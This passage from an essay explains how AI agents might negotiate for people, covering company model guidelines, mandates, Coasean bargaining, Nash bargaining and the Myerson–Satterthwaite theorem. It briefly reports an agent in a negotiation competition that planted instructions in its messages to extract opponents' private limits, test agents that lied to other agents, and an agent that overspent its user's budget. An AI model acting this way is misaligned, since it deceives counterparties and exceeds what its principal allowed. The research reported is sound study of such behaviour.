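For now, the nearest thing to a professional code is the guidance each company writes for its own models. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. Claude has three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (businesses that build products on Claude) and users. Anyone else Claude deals with is a non-principal.

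Anthropic wants Claude to keep caring about the wellbeing of non-principals, meaning those it isn't acting for. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude should also be "courteous to other non-principal AI agents" if they are courteous too. Claude doesn't have to follow these agents' instructions, and may treat them with suspicion if they show ill intent.

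Anthropic's standard of honesty is stricter than the one for lawyers. Claude is not supposed to tell even white lies, which would seem to rule out the bluff about $7,800. Claude could refuse to say what Ana would accept, but it couldn't give a false figure. If Ben's agent can bluff and Ana's can't, Ana is at some disadvantage. How much she loses depends on how far Ben's agent believes other agents, and a seller's agent known never to bluff might benefit from being believed.

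OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". The revised Spec's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that care includes considering the circumstances of "those affected" and following relevant social and professional norms.

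Ben is affected by the sale of the car, but attending to his circumstances could mean telling him the truth or giving him a discount because he is short of money. The reference to professional norms doesn't settle what the agent should do either, since lawyers' norms allow some bluffing and those of other professions may not. The Spec also ranks OpenAI, developers and users in a chain of command for conflicting instructions. This ranking helps when a user wants something that a developer has forbidden, but not when Ana and Ben, who are both users, each give reasonable instructions to their own agents.

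Both companies therefore expect some regard for people outside the principal's side. Anthropic's negotiation example limits this regard more clearly, because it excludes representing the other party. OpenAI's idea of care could reach further, but it leaves more to the model's judgment. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A good hard case to add would be an agent that says nothing about a gearbox because nobody asked.

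### What Anthropic asked the law firms

Anthropic seems to think its general principles need more detail. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company was consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate for people over the price of goods, customer service disputes or salaries. In Colliander's account of the story, the information came from two people with knowledge of the matter, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, the company wanted to understand how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side. 凤凰网 describes the aim as a set of "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other.

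Anthropic was weighing, among other things, how often an agent should check back with its principal. If Ana's agent asks her about every message, it saves her little work in selling the car, but if it never asks, it may agree to something she would have refused. After the gym story came out, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) advised people to review and approve what their agents do, particularly where it may involve other users. This would have given the man in Melbourne a chance to stop the cancellation, but it would not have protected the stranger from a user who was happy to approve it. Checking back mainly protects the principal, and it protects other people only as far as the principal cares about them.

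Anthropic was also considering how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Some suspicion is necessary. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who has run more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, found one agent trying to trick another into revealing private information by putting instructions in its messages. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had already listed malicious instructions hidden in a website among the ways a third party could mislead an assistant.

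Two of Anthropic's experiments from August show why it can't simply make its agents more suspicious. In one, an agent made decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four others. One of the four lied at a fixed rate, and the agent wasn't warned that any of them might lie. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could catch the liar by comparing them. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. More suspicion would have helped the Sonnet models here.

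In the other experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, and the facts that pointed to the right one were spread among them. To choose well, they had to believe what a single colleague told them, even when it went against the apparent consensus. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent given all the facts got nearly every case right. More suspicion would probably have led the groups to choose worse. An agent needs to check claims against each other and against other evidence, which is harder than simply becoming more or less trusting. For Ben's agent, this might mean asking for the mechanic's report whether or not Ana's agent seems friendly.

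The third idea was for the user to sign a document confirming what the agent is there to do and which rules it must follow. Colliander compares it to a power of attorney. Ana's *mandate* (her instructions and limits) might look like this, with one column for her own choices and another for rules that apply to every agent.

| Ana decides | Ana can't change |
|---|---|
| The agent may accept $7,500 or more | It may not make false statements about the car |
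| It must ask her before accepting less than $7,800 | It may not use or cancel anything that belongs to someone else without permission |
| It must keep her lowest price secret | It may not trick another agent into revealing private information |
| It may spend up to $40 of her money to help the buyer | If another agent has conflicting instructions for the same thing, it must stop and ask her unless she has already agreed to a way of settling it |

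Ana's signature is enough to settle the choices in the left-hand column, because they concern her money and her secrets. The rules in the right-hand column need more than her signature because they protect Ben and people like the stranger at the gym. They have to hold even when Ana would rather they didn't, and Ben's agent needs some way of knowing that they apply.

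## Letting two agents bargain

Suppose Ana's agent and Ben's agent both follow rules like these, but Ana and Ben still want different things. The agents could settle the matter by making a deal. Some writers expect such deals to settle many conflicts that today end in a ban or a lawsuit, or go unsettled.

The idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that when one group harms another, the two can often resolve the problem by one paying the other. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* gives the example of fishermen who lose out when plantations grow bananas. If the fishermen pay the plantation owners to grow fewer, both groups can be better off.

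Suppose Ben plays the drums on Sunday mornings. Playing is worth $30 to him, and quiet is worth $50 to Ana, who lives next door. If the building's rules allow drums, Ana can pay Ben $40 to stop, which leaves each of them $10 better off. If the rules guarantee quiet, Ben would have to pay Ana at least $50 for permission, which is more than playing is worth to him. Sunday morning is quiet either way. If bargaining costs nothing and it's clear who holds which right, people will reach the most valuable outcome whoever holds the right at the start. Economists call this the Coase theorem.

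In practice, bargaining takes time and can be embarrassing. Ana has to knock on Ben's door, haggle with him and check that he keeps his word. If avoiding all that is worth $25 to the two of them together, a deal that gains them $20 isn't worth making, and the drumming continues.

Personal agents could bring that cost close to zero. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, makes the hopeful case in a personal essay, *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. In his example, a delivery truck's agent sees a charge for entering a street because a child there has asthma, and compares it with the cost of a detour. A ban would stop essential trips along with trivial ones, but a charge stops only those worth less than the harm they do. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, everyone's agents can drop their charges and clear the road. Krier also expects agents to help people with little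 power, because 10,000 residents could form a coalition against a polluting factory almost instantly.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts. People often settle quickly because their time is scarce. An agent is limited by computing power instead, so it can hold many negotiations at once and start them much earlier. In one example, an agent begins bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027. The paper leaves open whether people will be better off overall.

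As with the clinic's slots, who pays still depends on who holds the right at the start. Krier concedes this and adds that the starting point can also change the outcome. For example, a poor farmer who needs cash might sell a factory the right to pollute, though he would never sell it if he were richer. Krier thinks existing law should set the starting rights and democratic politics should change them where necessary.

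### Procedures for reaching a deal

Two agents also need a procedure for bargaining. *Agent-based persuasion model with concessions dependent on emotion and time beliefs* separates the protocol, the rules for exchanging offers, from the way each agent decides what to concede. A platform can impose a protocol on everyone but has less control over those decisions.

In *Rules of Encounter* (1994), the computer scientists Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin treated the design of such procedures as an engineering problem. They wanted rules that would lead agents to good deals even if each agent cared only about its own side. Their *monotonic concession protocol* works as follows.

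1. Both agents propose a deal at the same time.
2. If either agent likes the other's proposal at least as much as its own, they have a deal. (If both do, a coin toss decides between the two proposals.)
3. Otherwise, each agent either repeats its proposal or makes one that is better for the other side. It can't take back a concession.
4. If neither concedes, the bargaining ends without a deal.

These rules make sure the bargaining ends, but they don't determine who should concede. For that, Rosenschein and Zlotkin used the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen's idea that the side with more to lose from a breakdown should concede. Each agent's score is its gain from its own proposal minus its gain from the other's, divided by its gain from its own. The agent with the lower score concedes, by just enough that the other has to concede next.

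Suppose Ana would accept as little as $7,500 for the car with the worn gearbox, and Ben would pay up to $8,000. Ana's agent opens at $7,950 and Ben's at $7,600. Ana would gain $450 from her agent's proposal and $100 from Ben's, so her number is 350/450, or 0.78. Ben's is 350/400, or 0.88. Her number is lower, so her agent concedes. If prices move in steps of $10, the bargaining goes like this.

| Round | Ana's agent asks | Ben's agent offers | Ana's number | Ben's number | Who concedes next |
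|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7,950 | $7,600 | 0.78 | 0.88 | Ana's agent |
| 2 | $7,890 | $7,600 | 0.74 | 0.73 | Ben's agent |
| 3 | $7,890 | $7,620 | 0.69 | 0.71 | Ana's agent |
| 4 | $7,870 | $7,620 | 0.68 | 0.66 | Ben's agent |
| 17 | $7,750 | $7,750 | – | – | Deal |

They meet exactly halfway between their limits. This is also the *Nash bargaining solution*, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It picks the deal that makes this product as large as possible:

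(what Ana gets − what she would have without a deal) × (what Ben gets − what he would have without a deal)

For the car, the product is (price − 7,500) × (8,000 − price), which is largest at $7,750. Zeuthen's rule leads to that price because, at each step, the agent whose proposal has the smaller product concedes.

Nash proved that the product formula is the only one that meets the following four conditions. No other available deal should be better for both sides. Two sides in identical positions should gain equally. Removing options they wouldn't have chosen anyway shouldn't change the deal, nor should changing the units in which each side measures its gains.

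The condition about units solves the problem at the clinic, where Chloe's agent scored everything on a scale three times too large, which changed who got a slot. Suppose Ana and Ben are planning a weekend away. The table shows how much each would gain compared with staying at home.

| Plan | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Total | Total if Ana's agent triples her scores | Product | Product if Ana's agent triples her scores |
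|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 7 | 1 | 8 | 22 | 7 | 21 |
| Lake | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 32 | 96 |
| Mountains | 2 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 66 |

Agents that maximise the total would choose the mountains, or the seaside if Ana's agent used the larger scale. Agents that maximise the product would choose the lake on either scale. So two agents can use the Nash solution without first agreeing how many of Ben's points one of Ana's is worth.

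This doesn't make the result fair. If Ana loses her job and would now take $7,000 for the car, the halfway price falls to $7,500, and she gets less because she needs the money more. The Nash solution favours whoever can more easily walk away from the deal, and some people will think a shared rule ought to do the opposite.

The agents also face a practical problem, because they can find the halfway price only if they know both limits. If Ana's agent convinces Ben's that she won't go below $7,800, the halfway price rises to $7,900. Ben's agent has the same reason to understate the most he would pay.

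### What secrecy costs

Even people who wish each other well can run into this problem. *Can Coase or Pigou stop my friend from smoking?* (andresdeloera) describes an environmental economist who hates that a friend smokes. Both agree that the smoking harms the economist, and both want to find the best amount of smoking, but neither can credibly give the other the information needed to work it out. Governments can't easily step in either. *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* (Andrei and Garlappi, 2025) points out that traditional regulation needs precise knowledge of the harm, and Coase's alternative needs frictionless bargaining.

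In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, in general, no bargaining procedure can overcome this. Their theorem holds under the following conditions.

- One seller has one item, and there is one possible buyer.
- Each side knows what the item is worth to itself, but knows only how likely the other side's possible values are.
- The two values are independent, so knowing one reveals nothing about the other.
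- The ranges of possible values overlap, so a trade might or might not be worthwhile.
- Both sides care only about their average gain in money.

Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, unless an outsider adds money or someone takes part at an expected loss. This assumes that both sides act in their own interest.

The theorem covers every procedure, even a conversation of 10,000 messages between two brilliant agents, because a neutral program could replace the conversation. Ana and Ben would each tell the program what the item is worth to them, and it would bargain exactly as their agents would have. If the agents were already bargaining as well as they could, neither Ana nor Ben could gain by lying to the program. So the proof only has to rule out programs that people have good reason to be honest with.

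But paying people to be honest costs too much. Suppose Ana is selling a bicycle that is worth $60 to her and $96 to Ben. The program could charge Ben the value Ana reports and pay Ana the value Ben reports. Neither would have a reason to lie, because each person's report would affect whether they trade but not that person's own price. But Ben would pay $60 and Ana would receive $96, so someone else would have to provide the other $36, which is the whole gain from the trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other payments can avoid a shortfall altogether.

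### How much the two sides lose

The standard example shows the size of the loss. The item's value to the buyer and the value the seller gives up by selling it are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each side submits a sealed offer. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

If Ben offered the full value of the bicycle, he would miss no worthwhile trades with an honest seller, but he would pay more than he had to. When he raises his offer a little, he makes a trade more likely, but he also pays more in every trade he would have made anyway. Ana faces the same choice in reverse. In one Nash equilibrium, they follow these formulas:

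Ben's offer = ⅔ × value + 1/12

Ana's offer = ⅔ × cost + 1/4

Ben's offer reaches Ana's asking price only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. If 1 stands for $120, that is a gap of $30. When the bicycle is worth $96 to Ben and $60 to Ana, he offers $74, she asks for $70, and they trade at $72. When it's worth $84 to Ben, he offers $66 and she still asks for $70, so they don't trade, although a trade would have left them $24 better off in total.

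To find the average loss, call the gap between value and cost *x*. Small gaps are more common than large ones, with frequency proportional to 1 − *x*. Adding up *x*(1 − *x*) over all gaps from 0 to 1 gives the average possible gain, 1/6. The same sum from 1/4 to 1 gives Ana and Ben's average gain, 9/64, which is 27/32, or about 84%, of what was possible. In dollars, they gain $16.88 on average out of a possible $20. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the ones that would have produced the smallest gains.

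Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure has a higher average gain in this example. A designer might still prefer a simpler procedure, such as a fixed price of $60 that each side can only accept or refuse. Ana and Ben would then get 75% of the possible gain on average and would never have a reason to bluff.

### What better agents could change

An average of 84% is much better than the nothing neighbours get when bargaining is too much trouble. The hopeful case may therefore mostly hold for small harms like drums or diesel fumes, despite the theorem. Agents can make it worthwhile to attempt many deals, even if some fail.

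Agents could also change the conditions. If public information showed that the bicycle was worth between $80 and $100 to Ben and between $40 and $60 to Ana, the ranges would no longer overlap, and Ana and Ben could always trade at $70. But Shahidi and colleagues expect that firms with richer information about people's preferences could charge each customer a different price, and that consumers' agents might withhold information in response. Finding more buyers and sellers also helps, because anyone who bluffs is then more likely to lose the trade to a competitor.

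More skill at bargaining wouldn't remove the loss, because Ana and Ben already make the best possible offers in the example, and those offers are why some of their trades fail. A duty of honesty wouldn't remove it either, since Ben isn't lying when he offers $66 for a bicycle worth $84 to him. The agents could agree to show each other Ana's and Ben's real limits, but then Ana and Ben would each have a reason to give their own agent a false limit.

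Language models may not behave as the theory assumes. *Agentic markets* points out that they don't necessarily play equilibrium strategies, and that their results depend heavily on their instructions and on how the negotiation is set up.

### A competition between negotiating agents

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition to test how instructions affect agents' bargaining. The 278 entrants, from more than 40 countries, wrote instructions for agents, which took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the first round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final round, 197 agents bargained over a chair, a job contract and a rental contract, and each met every other agent in both roles. The contracts covered several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on those that mattered less to them.

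A language model then rated how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. Agents with warmer instructions did better overall, mostly because they reached more deals, though they earned fewer points than colder agents in the deals they made. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they reached one less often.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the entries. One agent had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other agents routinely walked away from it. Another had instructions to act like a therapist and build rapport, but also to use everything it learned to get as much as it could from the deal. This agent did well at reaching deals, claiming value for itself and leaving the other side satisfied.

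Instructions clearly mattered a great deal. Agents reached deals over the chair in 40% to 86% of their negotiations, although they all faced almost the same opponents. It's less clear that warmth caused the difference, because people chose their own agents' styles, and those who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways. The agents also couldn't remember each other from earlier negotiations. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, since someone with poor alternatives may put up with cold treatment.

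After seeing how their agents did in the first round, the entrants made them less warm and more dominant on average. If ordinary users do the same in the hope of better terms, they may all reach fewer deals.

One of the agents that claimed the most value used the trick mentioned earlier to learn its opponents' private limits. Other agents rated their dealings with it among the lowest 4% in the competition. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the best all-round agent carefully worked out its goals and the point at which it would walk away before each negotiation, and kept these plans secret from the other side.

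This kind of manipulation can still end in a deal. If Ben's agent learns that Ana would take $7,500 for her car, it can offer $7,510, and Ana's agent, though loyal, might well accept. There's no Myerson–Satterthwaite loss, but Ben gets nearly all of the $500 gain. A protocol that measures only whether deals are completed would count this as a success.

Agents are already good at some kinds of bargaining. *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* presents agents that outperformed trained business students. But an agent can negotiate well and still exceed its mandate. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the agent negotiated the price down from $1,000 to $900 and bought it.

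### Advice, coaching or delegation

Many people would rather not hand over the whole negotiation. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in 81 groups of three. Each player placed a different private value on each colour. On every turn, one player proposed a swap, and the other two privately accepted or declined it. If both accepted, one of them was chosen at random to make the trade.

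Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help available in each. An *adviser* recommended a move, which the player could change. A *coach* commented on a move the player had already drafted. A *delegate* made the move itself, and the player couldn't stop it. All three used the same model, and players could always choose to play without the help. Afterwards, 44% of players said they would choose the adviser for another game, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none of them.

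In an earlier experiment with the same game, groups without AI achieved 54% of the greatest possible gain. Access to the delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for the adviser and less than 3 for the coach. The evidence for the delegate is only suggestive. If the delegate had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, or 10% after correcting for the three comparisons Zhu and colleagues made.

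They think the delegate did better because people tended to weaken good proposals. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often to shrink the trade than to enlarge it. But players had only 60 seconds to propose a swap, and the model used about 10, so some may have run out of time to consider the advice. A possible compromise is an agent that acts by itself but gives its user a short time to veto each deal. Even with the delegate available, groups missed more than a third of the possible gain.

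Unlike a negotiation between two parties, the game also had externalities, because a trade between two players could hurt a third. When Ana sells her red chips to Ben, Chloe can no longer buy them, even if she would have paid more.

### People outside the deal

Krier's delivery truck example can illustrate how much harm this might do. Suppose the law lets the truck use any street, and it normally drives down Ana's, where its fumes cost her $5. It could drive down Chloe's street instead, which would cost the company $2 more in fuel and cost Chloe $8. Ana's agent pays the company $3 to take the detour. Ana is $2 better off and the company is $1 better off, but Chloe is $8 worse off. Both agents are loyal and honest, but their deal leaves Ana, Chloe and the company $5 worse off in total.

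If Chloe also had an agent, it could join the bargaining, but she would have to pay the company to keep the truck on Ana's street. Ana would pay up to $5 for the detour, which would leave the company $3 ahead, so Chloe must pay slightly more than $3 to outbid her. The truck then goes where it would have gone without any bargaining, and Chloe has lost just over $3. Making bargaining easier also makes it easier to collect money for not causing a nuisance.

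If residents had a right to charge for fumes, the truck would take Ana's street and pay her $5, and Chloe would pay nothing. So starting rights matter even more once everyone has an agent. Chloe's agent also has to find out about the deal in time, and some affected people may be impossible to identify. For instance, when agents send out thousands of job applications, employers find it harder to pick the right candidate, but no applicant can tell who lost a job as a result.

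Once everyone is included, any one of them may hold out for more money. In Krier's example, a developer needs the consent of every homeowner in a neighbourhood. The homeowners' agents could form a club, and each owner would privately tell it the least they would accept. The club would then make the developer a single offer, and every owner would get the same payment if it succeeded. Krier argues that nobody would gain by exaggerating, since an inflated figure could make the deal fail without increasing the owner's share.

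Paying every owner the same amount doesn't always work. Suppose three owners would accept $1,000, $2,000 and $9,000, and the project is worth $15,000 to the developer. It should go ahead, because the owners need only $12,000 between them. But equal payments would have to be at least $9,000 each, or $27,000 in total. Paying each owner the minimum they state would keep the total to $12,000 if they were honest, but it gives them all a reason to exaggerate. The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that when everyone must consent and each person's minimum is private, the chance of agreement can fall towards zero as the group grows.

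Krier also suggests charging people a regular fee proportional to the price they claim. A 5% fee would cost the third owner $450 each time. This would discourage bluffing, but people who honestly care about where they live would also have to pay for it, and someone would have to set the rate for everybody.

Groups can also fail to settle even when nobody has secrets. Suppose an internet company offers a group discount that saves three households a total of $120 a month if they all join, or $90 if only two do. With an equal split, each of the three saves $40. But Ana and Ben could leave Chloe out and save $45 each. Chloe could then offer Ben $50 to join her instead, and keep $40. Ana would now get nothing, so she could offer Chloe more than $40. However the three households divide the $120, some pair could do better without the third.

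*The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) describes this kind of endless renegotiation as a direct challenge to broad versions of the Coase theorem. Coase had already responded to such examples, saying they hadn't changed his views. People usually stop bargaining eventually, partly because making another offer is tiring. Agents that can keep making offers all night for a few cents have less reason to stop, so they need a rule for when a deal becomes final.

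## Getting people's real wishes into the dealings

Ana's and Ben's agents can each bargain only for what they believe their principal wants. Ana's agent may be wrong because it never learned what she wants, or because she misled it to get a better deal. The agent can ask her, but asking won't help if she has a reason to lie.

### What an agent learns in five minutes

*Project Swap* (2026) is Anthropic's own account of the book swap in which ruthless agents did only slightly better than considerate ones. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Each person's agent then pitched, haggled and made deals with the others on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a summer read they would enjoy.

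The participants also ranked 10 books by how much each interested them. 凤凰网 reports that they gave these rankings to their agents before the trading, but according to Anthropic the rankings were for scoring how well the agents represented them. An agent that had the ranking would have had little left to learn about which books its participant wanted.

After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked 61% of the pairs of books the way its person did. That is about 27 of the 45 pairs that ten books make, while guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it's still a weak basis for trading. If people's ratings and the agents' guesses both follow a bell curve, 61% agreement means a correlation of about 0.34. By the person's own ratings, the book the agent thinks is the best of the ten would then be, on average, only about a third as far above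 an average book as their real favourite is.

Two agents can both count a swap as a success even though it leaves both people worse off, because each agent can be wrong about what its principal wants. Suppose Ana's agent and Ben's agent each believe their own principal would prefer the other person's book, and each has an independent 61% chance of being right. If they swap, both people gain 37% of the time, one gains and the other loses 48% of the time, and both lose 15% of the time.

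Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their participants. The company then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and different instructions, including instructions to be tough or cooperative. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Telling an agent what one likes to read is therefore more useful than telling it to drive a hard bargain.

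An older result also suggests that traders need information more than skill. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, recounts a 1993 experiment in which programs bid at random but couldn't trade at a loss. They achieved close to the same share of the possible gains as human traders, while programs without that restriction did not. To avoid trading at a loss, a program has to know what the item is worth to the person it trades for, and the book-swapping agents often lacked this knowledge.

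The 61% figure has limits of its own. It treats a mix-up between someone's first and last choices the same as one between their fifth and sixth, so it doesn't show how costly the mistakes were. A personal agent that has read someone's email for a year should also know more than one that has chatted for five minutes. (Even then, old receipts show what people bought, which may be what they could afford and not what they wanted.)

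An agent can also ask before it commits. Suppose a good swap is worth $10 to Ana, a bad one costs her $10, and her agent is right 61% of the time. If it swaps without asking, she gains $2.20 on average. If it asks first and swaps only when she wants to, she gains $6.10. Asking is therefore worth $3.90, which may not justify interrupting her at work. If the stakes were $1,000 each way, asking would be worth $390.

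### When people mislead their own agents

Suppose Ana is selling a desk. She would accept $40 or more (her floor), and Ben would pay up to $80 (his ceiling). Their agents have agreed to exchange these limits and split the difference. Either person can *shade*, that is, give their own agent a tougher limit than the real one.

| | Ben tells his agent $80 | Ben tells his agent $55 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana tells her agent $40 | Price $60. Each gains $20 | Price $47.50. Ana gains $7.50, Ben $32.50 |
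| Ana tells her agent $65 | Price $72.50. Ana gains $32.50, Ben $7.50 | No deal |

If Ben is honest, Ana gets $12.50 more by shading. If Ben shades, she does better to be honest, because she then gets $7.50 instead of nothing. Each would therefore like to be the only one who shades. If neither knows what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each shades at random with the same probability, *p*. Honesty then earns 20(1 − *p*) + 7.5*p* on average and shading earns 32.5(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 5/8. At that probability, Ana and Ben fail to make a deal 39% of the time, and each gains about $12.19 on average, compared with $20 if both were honest.

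Making the agents more loyal wouldn't change any number in the table. Shading depends on a loyal agent, since Ana gets $72.50 only if her agent would walk away from $64. A duty of honesty doesn't help much either. Claude isn't supposed to invent a false floor, but if Ana supplies one, Claude can repeat it in good faith.

An agent that knows Ana well might realize she would accept less than she says, perhaps because it has read an email in which she told her sister she would take $40. If the most Ben will pay is $60, the agent could ignore her instruction and sell the desk for $50, leaving her $10 better off than if it had walked away. But if other agents learn that it always does this, they will treat her minimum as $40 whatever she says.

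People can gain by misleading their agents even when the agents never exchange limits. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, studied people who each enter a few private facts into a learning agent, much as advertisers enter their figures on a website whose agent then bids for them in a series of auctions. Over many rounds, each agent does about as well as it would have done with the best single choice, given what the others did. A user can still do better by entering false facts, because these change how the agent acts, which in turn changes what the other agents do.

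In one of their examples, two firms make the same product, and the price falls as they make more of it. With the amounts converted into dollars, the firms could be Ana and Ben, who sell honey at a market. The price of a jar is $24 minus 20 cents for every jar on sale, and each jar costs $12 to produce. Ana's and Ben's agents decide how many jars to make.

| Cost that each tells their agent | Jars made | Price | Ana's profit | Ben's profit |
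|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say $12 | Ana 20, Ben 20 | $16.00 | $80.00 | $80.00 |
| Ana says $9, Ben says $12 | Ana 30, Ben 15 | $15.00 | $90.00 | $45.00 |
| Both say $9.60 | Ana 24, Ben 24 | $14.40 | $57.60 | $57.60 |

When Ana understates her costs, her agent makes too much honey, which by itself would lose her money. But Ben's agent responds to the lower price by making less, and this more than makes up for the loss. Her agent wouldn't have found this strategy alone, because it only responds to what Ben's agent has done and doesn't try to influence it. Ben has the same temptation, and in the equilibrium between the two of them both say $9.60 and both earn less than if they had been honest. (Their customers are better off, since a jar costs $1.60 less.)

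Lying doesn't always hurt the people who do it. Kolumbus and Nisan describe a game in which both users end up better off, and a group of games similar to matching pennies in which each user can gain by being the only one to lie, but the gain disappears in equilibrium. For two firms like the honey sellers, they proved that honesty is stable only if neither has any production costs or if one of them wouldn't produce anything anyway. The proofs apply to agents that deal with each other many times and users who can work out how the agents will respond. Few honey sellers could do that calculation, but another program could do it for them.

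### Sending someone with different goals

The most useful representative may be someone who doesn't want quite what the principal wants. The economist Thomas Schelling gave two reasons in 1960. A representative may have instructions that are hard to change, and if the other side can see this, it has no reason to press for more. Or the representative may have its own reason to hold out. For example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more credibly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in future claims.

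*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) analyses companies whose owners decide how to pay their managers. When companies compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner pays the manager more for extra production than it adds to profit. Suppose Ana hires a manager for her honey business and pays a bonus based on revenue minus 80% of costs. The manager will treat a jar that costs $12 to make as though it cost $9.60. If Ben does the same, the result is the last row of the honey table, and both are as badly off as if they had lied, even though nobody has.

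Fershtman and Judd found that owners do the opposite when companies sell somewhat different products and compete on price. They pay managers less for extra production than it adds to profit. This makes managers less eager to cut prices, which gives rivals less reason to cut theirs. Similarly, a user might gain from an agent that is gentler than they are. Owners distort the incentives less when they are uncertain about costs, and more when the two companies' costs tend to rise and fall together.

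These tactics depend on what the other side can see or learn. If Ben's agent can't know that Ana's agent has orders to hold out for $65, the orders can't affect what it offers, and they will sometimes lose her a good sale. This is a reason to publish only part of a mandate. Ben's agent needs to know that Ana's agent is forbidden to make false statements or cancel other people's bookings. But if Ana could also publish a minimum price, with proof that she can't change it before Sunday, she would have the kind of commitment Schelling described. Keeping the price private works less well when the same agents meet repeatedly, because they can learn each other's limits.

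### Rules under which honesty pays

Ana is tempted to shade because of how the agents set the price. As long as the sale goes through, every dollar she adds to her stated floor raises the price by 50 cents. A rule is *incentive-compatible* if nobody can gain by misstating their wishes. For every wish a person could really have, and every false one they could state instead, the following must hold:

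gain from stating the real wish ≥ gain from stating the false one

Splitting the difference fails this test, because Ana gains $20 by saying $40 and $32.50 by saying $65.

A simple way to get people to state their real wishes is to keep what they say from changing the price they pay or receive. A fixed price does this, as does an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Aldridge explains that bidding less than the item is worth to the bidder can only lose a purchase worth making, while bidding more can only win the item at a price above its worth to them.

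A rule that the economist Preston McAfee published in 1992 applies the same idea to several buyers and sellers. Suppose four people are selling identical desks, with floors of $40, $50, $60 and $75, and four buyers have ceilings of $90, $80, $62 and $55. Three sales are worth making, but the third, between the $60 seller and the $62 buyer, would gain only $2. McAfee's rule first tries a price of $65, halfway between the limits of the fourth seller and the fourth buyer, who won't trade anyway. The third buyer won't pay that much, so the rule cancels the third sale and uses its two limits as prices. The first two buyers pay $62 each and the first two sellers receive $60 each, leaving $4 for whoever runs the market. Nobody who trades can affect their own price, and getting honest limits this way costs $2 of the possible $82 in gains.

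The *revelation principle*, which economists developed in the 1970s, shows that no form of haggling can do better than the best rule that just asks people what they want. For any procedure, however much bluffing it involves, and any equilibrium that people reach under it, there is an incentive-compatible rule that asks people for their wishes and produces the same outcome.

The proof extends the earlier argument about bargaining, in which a neutral program took people's real values and bargained for them. A program can stand in for any other procedure in the same way. When the bicycle was worth $96 to Ben, his best offer was $74, so the program offers $74 if he reports his true value. If he reported only $84, the program would lower that figure too, and he would miss a sale worth $24 to him. The program already bluffs as much as is good for him, so he has no reason to bluff too.

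The principle lets designers look for the best rule among those under which telling the truth is in everyone's interest, without considering every possible way of haggling. But such a rule has to leave people at least as well off as they would be if they lied. Suppose a rule sells the desk for $55 to anyone who says it's worth $60 to them. Ben, for whom it is worth $80, could say $60 and gain $25, so the rule has to leave him at least $25 when he tells the truth. Sellers need similar rewards, and by the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem there often isn't enough gain from the trade to pay both.

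A personal agent can apply the same idea for its principal. Ana has much less reason to lie to an agent that uses her real limit to work out the best offer for her than to one that just passes on whatever limit she gives it. The agent can make that offer without lying to anyone.

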